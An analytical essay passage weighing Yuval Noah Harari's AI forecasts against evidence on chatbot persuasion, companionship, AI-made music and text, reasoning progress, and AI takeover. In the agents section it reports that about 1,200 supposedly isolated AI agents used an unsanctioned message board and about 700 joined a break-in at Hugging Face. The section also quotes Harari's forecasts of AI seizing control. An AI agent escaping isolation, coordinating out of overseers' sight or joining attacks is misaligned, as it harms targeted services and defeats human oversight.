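Harari also expected such knowledge to give its owner power over people. At the Carnegie Council he described a hypothetical case in which Facebook decides a US election by identifying the 100,000 undecided voters in Pennsylvania and working out what to say to each of them, "maybe different things". For this to work, a message written for one voter has to be more persuasive than a good message written for anybody.

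Personal information makes AI models slightly more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The study tried several ways of using personal information. One showed the model the participant's opinion and reasons before the conversation began, and others trained the system on data that also included age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points of persuasion on average and never more than one. Telling a model to fill its argument with facts and evidence had a much larger effect, raising the shift in opinion from about 8.3 points to 10.6. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

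Later experiments point the same way. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its advantage was the amount of argument it could produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since been coached.

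Some evidence favours tailoring more strongly. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports short debates in which the model was given basic facts about its opponent. When the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one 64.4% of the time. But that figure compares a model that has personal data with a human, so it does not show on its own how much the data added. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI mastering the art of persuasion* says the wider research finds that individualised messages beat generic ones. The big British experiments also found that tailoring helps, and their sample is large enough to show that the gain is small.

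Even a chatbot with no prior information about a person reads what she types and answers her particular objections. The experiments therefore measured only the value of information gathered beforehand, which is what Harari's Facebook example depends on. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, and some of that gain may come from the chatbot tailoring its replies to the person.

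Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions and give money. A conversation with AI raised petition signing by 12.8 points in one study and 19.7 in the other, which are large effects for about seven minutes of conversation. The versions that changed the most minds were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the fact-heavy approach was the least effective of eight at getting people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated in people who already supported the cause. The finding that personal data adds little may therefore not hold for getting supporters to turn out, which can also decide an election. All the participants were paid to take part, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters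 to talk to its chatbot.

One small study, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), tested sensors directly. It put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets and had a chatbot argue against their opinions. The chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size in half of the conversations, and participants did not know this was possible during the first half of the session. In that half, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole session, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

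Those differences are large, but it isn't clear that they came from reading the body, which is what would make them strong evidence for Harari's forecast. When the chatbot got the signals, it was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. In the other conversations it got neither the signals nor the instruction. It also asked fewer questions when it had both, so a more assertive style could explain the result. Giving it a stranger's heart rate with the same instruction would have shown whether the person's own signals made the difference. Wei and colleagues call the signals "ambiguous contextual indicators", which is close to Narayanan's objection that a heart rate means little without its context.

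The experiment does help to assess Harari's forecast about sensor-linked reading, due by 2027. A headset can already record a wearer's pulse and pupils for each message, but it can't determine what he called "the exact emotional impact of every sentence".

### Advice, companions and intimacy

Many people have begun asking machines for advice. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Questions about private life make up a smaller share. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classed 1.9% of messages as concerning relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so that share comes to about 340 million a week.

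This part of the forecast has partly come true. These figures count questions, so they don't show whether people followed the advice. A person who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband may ignore the answer. People also began asking without the kind of proof that Google Maps gives drivers. They seem to have needed only a chatbot that was cheap and would answer at any hour, for as long as they wanted to talk.

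Harari also gave intimacy as a reason people might trust machines. In his April 2023 essay for *The Economist*, he wrote that AI had gained the ability to "mass-produce intimate relationships with millions of people", and that intimacy was the most efficient weapon in a political battle for minds. Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or lover, are the most obvious example of such relationships. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Many were curious or wanted entertainment, and only about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships.

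OpenAI used a stricter measure, estimating in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people on one service. Harari's forecast of "millions" was fair if attachment on the human side is enough to make a relationship intimate. Knowing that the other party is a machine seems to weaken the effect. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that people felt less heard when a message was labeled as coming from AI.

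The political half of the claim remains untested. The large persuasion experiments used chatbots that participants had only just started talking to, and nobody has run one at that scale with a chatbot that people had used as a companion for two years. The limited evidence does not suggest that rapport is especially effective at changing opinions. In the 2025 British experiments, telling the model to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and invites people to talk about their own experience, did worse than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

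In all of this, people have mostly supplied the data themselves, in words, and biology, which Harari's formula treats as indispensable, has played little part. Kellogg Insight describes chatbot conversations as a possible new source of personal information for persuaders, and collecting it requires no wearable sensor. But words have limits that Harari's sensors were meant to remove. People can lie to a chatbot, and they can't tell it what they have never noticed about themselves. It may infer some of that from what they do say, but it still starts from their own account.

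## AI-made culture, and what Harari changed after ChatGPT

*Homo Deus* discusses art mainly as work that displaced workers might take up. Harari asked whether everyone would become an artist if machines replaced doctors, drivers and teachers. He doubted it, because "it is hard to see why artistic creation would be safe from the algorithms".

Harari's evidence was EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence), a program that David Cope, a musicology professor at the University of California in Santa Cruz, spent seven years writing. It composed 5,000 chorales in the style of Bach in a day. *Homo Deus* describes a contest at the University of Oregon in which pianists played one piece by Bach, one by EMI and one by Steve Larson, a professor there who was convinced people would easily hear the difference. The audience thought EMI's piece was by Bach, Bach's was by Larson and Larson's was by the computer.

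One vote on three pieces is weak evidence. Two of the six ways to match three pieces to three composers get every piece wrong, so an audience choosing at random would do this badly one time in three. The New York Times reported the contest in November 1997, as Kelly notes in a blog post, so a machine had passed for Bach in a concert hall nearly twenty years before Harari's book came out. Composers had not lost their work to it by then. EMI supports his claim that machines can compose, but its history gives reason not to expect the social result to follow quickly.

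Harari also did not forecast that human artists would disappear. Later in the same chapter of *Homo Deus*, he imagines a future in which humans "continue to compose music" while algorithms make most of the important decisions in their lives.

### What machines make and what people play

AI can now make music and poetry that most people cannot distinguish from human work. In a blind test that the French streaming service Deezer published in November 2025, 97% of listeners could not tell fully AI-generated music from human music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *50,000 AI tracks flood Deezer daily*. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, asked 1,634 people to tell poems by ChatGPT from poems by well-known writers. The participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, readers rated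 the AI poems higher than the human ones, but they rated poems lower when told that AI had written them.

Deezer also publishes the best series of figures on how much of this music exists. It uses its own detection tool and counts only fully AI-generated tracks.

| Date | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of all uploads | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | | |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | | |
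| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| Spring 2026 | | 44% | under 3% |
| July 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% | |

Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* gives the 2025 figures, and Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) gives those for spring 2026. In July, RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) gave the daily count, and Belfiore's *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (2026) reported that AI-generated tracks had passed half of uploads without affecting streams.

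Even AI music's small share of streams overstates how much people listen to it, because fraudsters upload AI tracks and have bots play them to collect royalties. In 2025, up to 85% of AI music streams were fraudulent, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. If the 85% rate held in January 2026, real listeners accounted for 15% of AI streams, or 0.15% to 0.45% of everything played on Deezer.

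Listeners have not necessarily rejected AI music. Deezer keeps it out of recommendations and had excluded more than 42 million tracks by October, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Many people also play it without knowing. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data showed that 57% did. If both figures describe the same population, at least 31% of users have AI tracks that they don't know about.

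People say they would rather not have AI music. In the same survey, 60% wanted fully AI-generated tracks kept out of the major charts. A survey by the data company Luminate, cited by Michigan Public, found that interest in AI music fell between May and November, mostly because people who had been positive turned negative. A few AI acts have still charted. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country digital sales, which takes only a few thousand downloads.

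Written text has a similar gap between supply and readership. The marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on a sample of English-language web articles and found that by late 2024 about half of the new ones were machine-written. Humans wrote 86% of the articles that ranked in Google Search. Detectors make mistakes, but too few to explain a difference that large.

Harari's 2016 forecast has therefore held up on what AI is able to create. AI music is being produced in huge quantities, though people still choose to listen to little of it. It is unclear whether art can support people who have lost other work, which depends on whether audiences will pay more for something because a person made it.

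### Culture becomes the main theme

In April 2023 Harari wrote in The Economist, in *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, that earlier fears about AI had "focused on machines using physical means to kill, enslave or replace people". He now thought the danger lay in language. Laws, money and gods have power because people tell one another about them and believe what they hear, so a machine that is good at language could reshape them without physical force.

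He built *Nexus*, published the following year, around this idea. On The Rich Roll Podcast's *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024), he argued that humans dominate the planet because millions of strangers can cooperate, and that information holds them together whether or not it is true. His example was portraits of Jesus. Artists have produced billions of them, none based on any record of what he looked like, yet they have united people for charity and for crusades. Because truth takes more effort to establish than fiction does to invent, Harari expects fiction to prevail when the supply of both increases.

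The argument explains well why stories matter, but it doesn't show that people will adopt a machine's stories. The IMF's *Humankind’s Comparative Advantage* (2024) introduces Harari's view with the claim that a nonhuman intelligence now generates the stories that sustain human societies. In December 2024, AI had generated a good deal of web text but no major religion, currency or constitution.

Harari took the idea further in a speech at Davos in January 2026 (World Economic Forum, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He compared AIs to immigrants who need no visas and travel at the speed of light. People who object to human immigrants say they take jobs, change the culture and may be politically disloyal. Harari was not sure this was true of all human immigrants, but he said it would "definitely" be true of AIs, whose loyalty would probably be to a company or government in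 the United States or China. He also said AI would take over anything made of words, including law, books and religion.

The host, a neuroscientist, said she would value a book by Harari more than one by an AI, much the same objection Klein had made with the example of his yoga teacher. Harari asked whether she would follow a human financial adviser with a moving life story or an AI with better advice. But readers may care a great deal who wrote a novel, even if investors have little reason to care who picked their shares. Harari's claim that AI will take over everything made of words is more plausible where people use words to get something done than where they want to hear from another person. Court rulings are a harder case, because a judge's authority comes from being appointed as well as from the quality of the text.

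In his essay, Harari (2023) recalled how followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, had treated anonymous online posts as sacred texts. He thought sects with holy texts written by a machine might come next, perhaps soon. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), the writer Adele Lopez described chatbot users spreading mystical writings about spirals and recursion that their chatbots had produced. These were loose online circles without a settled scripture, so the forecast has been partly borne out at most. At Davos, Harari asked his audience to suppose there was an AI religion with millions of believers, but he did not predict one. In the essay, he likewise asked readers to imagine what mass-produced fake news could do to the 2024 US election, which is too vague to score.

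Harari made a firmer forecast at the CogX festival in September 2023. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying it was "very likely" that "in the next few years" AI would "eat up all of human culture" and start producing a new one. AI companies have trained their models on much of what people have written and recorded, which fits the first half of the forecast if "all" is read as "a great deal". There is less evidence of a new culture. Most of the AI music on Deezer has hardly any listeners, and the ChatGPT poems that readers liked were imitations of dead poets. If "the next few years" means five, the forecast runs until 2028.

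### How Harari remembers his timing

Harari now says that AI has arrived much sooner than he expected. In October 2024 he told The Rich Roll Podcast that in 2016 AI was a "tiny cloud on the horizon" that might arrive "in decades or even centuries". In March 2025, according to Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), he said that while writing *Homo Deus* he thought AI might be hundreds of years away and regarded it as philosophical speculation with little direct effect on people's lives.

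His early texts read differently on work, and *Homo Deus* gave readers in 2016 reason to worry about their jobs. In it he predicted that telemarketers and insurance underwriters would lose theirs by 2033, seventeen years after publication. At the Carnegie Council in 2017, he expected self-driving vehicles to multiply within fifteen years. He also wrote that the division of life into a period of learning and then one of working would be obsolete "very soon". In medicine, he wrote, people had "already crossed this line" and begun to let algorithms decide.

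His recollection fits better if "AI" means a machine that can outthink people in general. *Homo Deus* spends little time on that possibility, and mostly reports the fears of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Week Three*, Chace's review of the book, called its treatment of the subject "surprisingly cursory". In his 2018 essay for The Atlantic, Harari expected humans to stay far ahead of computers in many fields for "a few more decades".

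That forecast has held up poorly in mathematics. If "a few more decades" means at least twenty years, Harari expected the human lead to last until 2038 or later. But in November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A month earlier, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had published a refutation of two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science, based on a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced.

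He said "numerous fields", though, and people still lead in some. No machine can do a plumber's work in an old house. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed, unaided, only an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Harari said at Davos that "at the present moment, we still think better". His forecast, as worded, is not yet wrong, but he clearly underestimated how fast machines would improve at abstract reasoning. He also expected AI to affect employment sooner than it has, and his recent account mentions only his mistake about reasoning.

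### Oracles, agents and sovereigns

Since 2023 Harari has said in nearly every talk that AI is an agent and not a tool. The idea was already in *Homo Deus*, where he wrote that algorithms that became all-knowing oracles "may well evolve into agents and finally into sovereigns". He adapted this scheme from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorted future AIs into oracles, genies and sovereigns.

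Harari explains the three stages with Waze, a navigation app:

1. As an oracle, Waze answers a question. The driver asks for the fastest route and decides whether to take it.
2. As an agent, Waze controls a self-driving car. The passenger gives it "only a final aim", such as getting home quickly, and it does the rest without supervision.
3. As a sovereign, Waze decides for everybody. Suppose one road is jammed and another is clear. If Waze tells all the drivers, they will jam the clear road too, so it may tell only half of them and keep the others in the dark.

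The last step is the cleverest, because Waze can take it without wanting power. Once everyone follows Waze, its advice changes the traffic it describes, and it can only do its job by managing people.

He then imagined personal assistants modelled on Microsoft's Cortana, which would talk to one another on their owners' behalf, arrange meetings and vet job applicants. Microsoft dropped the Cortana app from Windows in 2023, but his description closely fits the agents of 2026, which take a goal and work towards it for hours. They also communicate with one another, though not always on their owners' behalf. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

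Companies put agents to work because they were useful for writing code. As with personal advice, people did not wait for the proof that Harari expected. The sovereign stage has not arrived, unless it includes the recommendation systems that determine what billions of people see.

Harari did change how he expects machines to gain power. In 2016 he wrote that "the algorithms won't revolt and enslave us" and that people would follow their advice because ignoring it would be madness. At Davos ten years later he told the story of the British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, saw that their employers were rich and weak, and took the country. He argued that leaders expect such treachery from human soldiers but don't consider it when they bring in AI. He still expects people to give up many decisions willingly, but treachery by machines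 had no comparable place in his early account.

His main question at Davos, whether countries should recognise AIs as legal persons, also goes back to 2016. In the book extract, he pointed out that companies can own land and sue and that gods owned much of ancient Sumer, and he wrote that people "might soon grant similar status to algorithms".

### What he missed in Myanmar

On The Rich Roll Podcast, Harari admitted that he "didn't pay attention" to what Facebook's algorithms were doing in Myanmar when he published *Homo Deus*, an oversight more telling than his remarks about timing. Facebook had set its algorithms to increase engagement, the time people spend on the site, and they promoted posts that provoked anger and fear because those kept people there. In Myanmar, where Facebook was in effect the whole internet for many users, they promoted conspiracy theories about the Rohingya, a Muslim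 minority. Between 2016 and 2018, an ethnic cleansing campaign killed thousands of Rohingya and drove out hundreds of thousands. Harari said that hatred of the Rohingya was much older than Facebook and that Facebook's managers had not intended any of this.

A 2022 Amnesty International report reached a similar conclusion about Facebook's part, so what Harari admitted to missing was real. His book did warn about Facebook, but the warning was about the targeting of undecided voters, as in his Pennsylvania example. He was looking for a system that understood each person deeply, and he overlooked a cruder one that only had to learn which posts kept people scrolling. Personal data added little in recent persuasion experiments, which suggests that the cruder system deserved more of his attention.

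*Nexus* corrects this by treating social media feeds as the first AIs whose decisions changed history. This correction is the clearest case of Harari revising his views in response to events.

### Forecasts for 2028 and 2036

Harari made his latest dated forecasts in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, recorded around 20 August 2026. He said that by 2028 people might have crossed some critical thresholds, a line that El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) put in its headline. In InoSMI's Russian translation, *ИИ нас победит* (2026), he says AI will take control within ten years if the race to develop it keeps accelerating. A Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026), also quotes a softer version in which he calls this outcome quite likely on current trends.

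He went into most detail about finance. He argues that few people understand the bond market even now, because it involves huge amounts of data and difficult mathematics, which AI handles easily. He therefore expects investors and officials to leave more decisions to AI, and AI to devise instruments too complicated for any human to follow. *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI* (cnyes, 2026) summarises his scenario for the next crash, in which advisers tell the president that they don't know why the markets are falling, but that the AI has recommended a course of action and they have to trust it. It also reports that he expects AI to gain control of relationships and of civilisation's major decisions over the same ten years.

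The forecast for 2028 is too vague to score unless Harari names the thresholds. The one about finance can be tested in 2036 by asking whether central bankers and regulators can still explain what the markets are doing and overrule the machines. That may be hard to settle, since regulators did not fully understand the markets in 2008 either. In Business Insider's *'Sapiens' author warns AI's real timeline is 200 years*, Harari gives a much longer timescale, expecting the main consequences of AI to unfold over about two centuries. The two timescales are compatible, because control can change quickly and the consequences can take generations to unfold, but only the ten-year forecast could be proved wrong in his lifetime.

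Harari insists that none of this is inevitable. In the interview he said that humans were still in control in 2026 and called talk of inevitability irresponsible. He singled out Elon Musk, who also expects AI to take over within ten years and who, in Harari's telling, asks what he could do about it despite being the richest man in the world and the head of a leading AI company. Harari's condition is better than the general disclaimer in *Homo Deus* because he stated in advance what would have to change. His forecast will have failed if the race continues and people still run the financial system in 2036, but not if governments slow the race and humans keep control.
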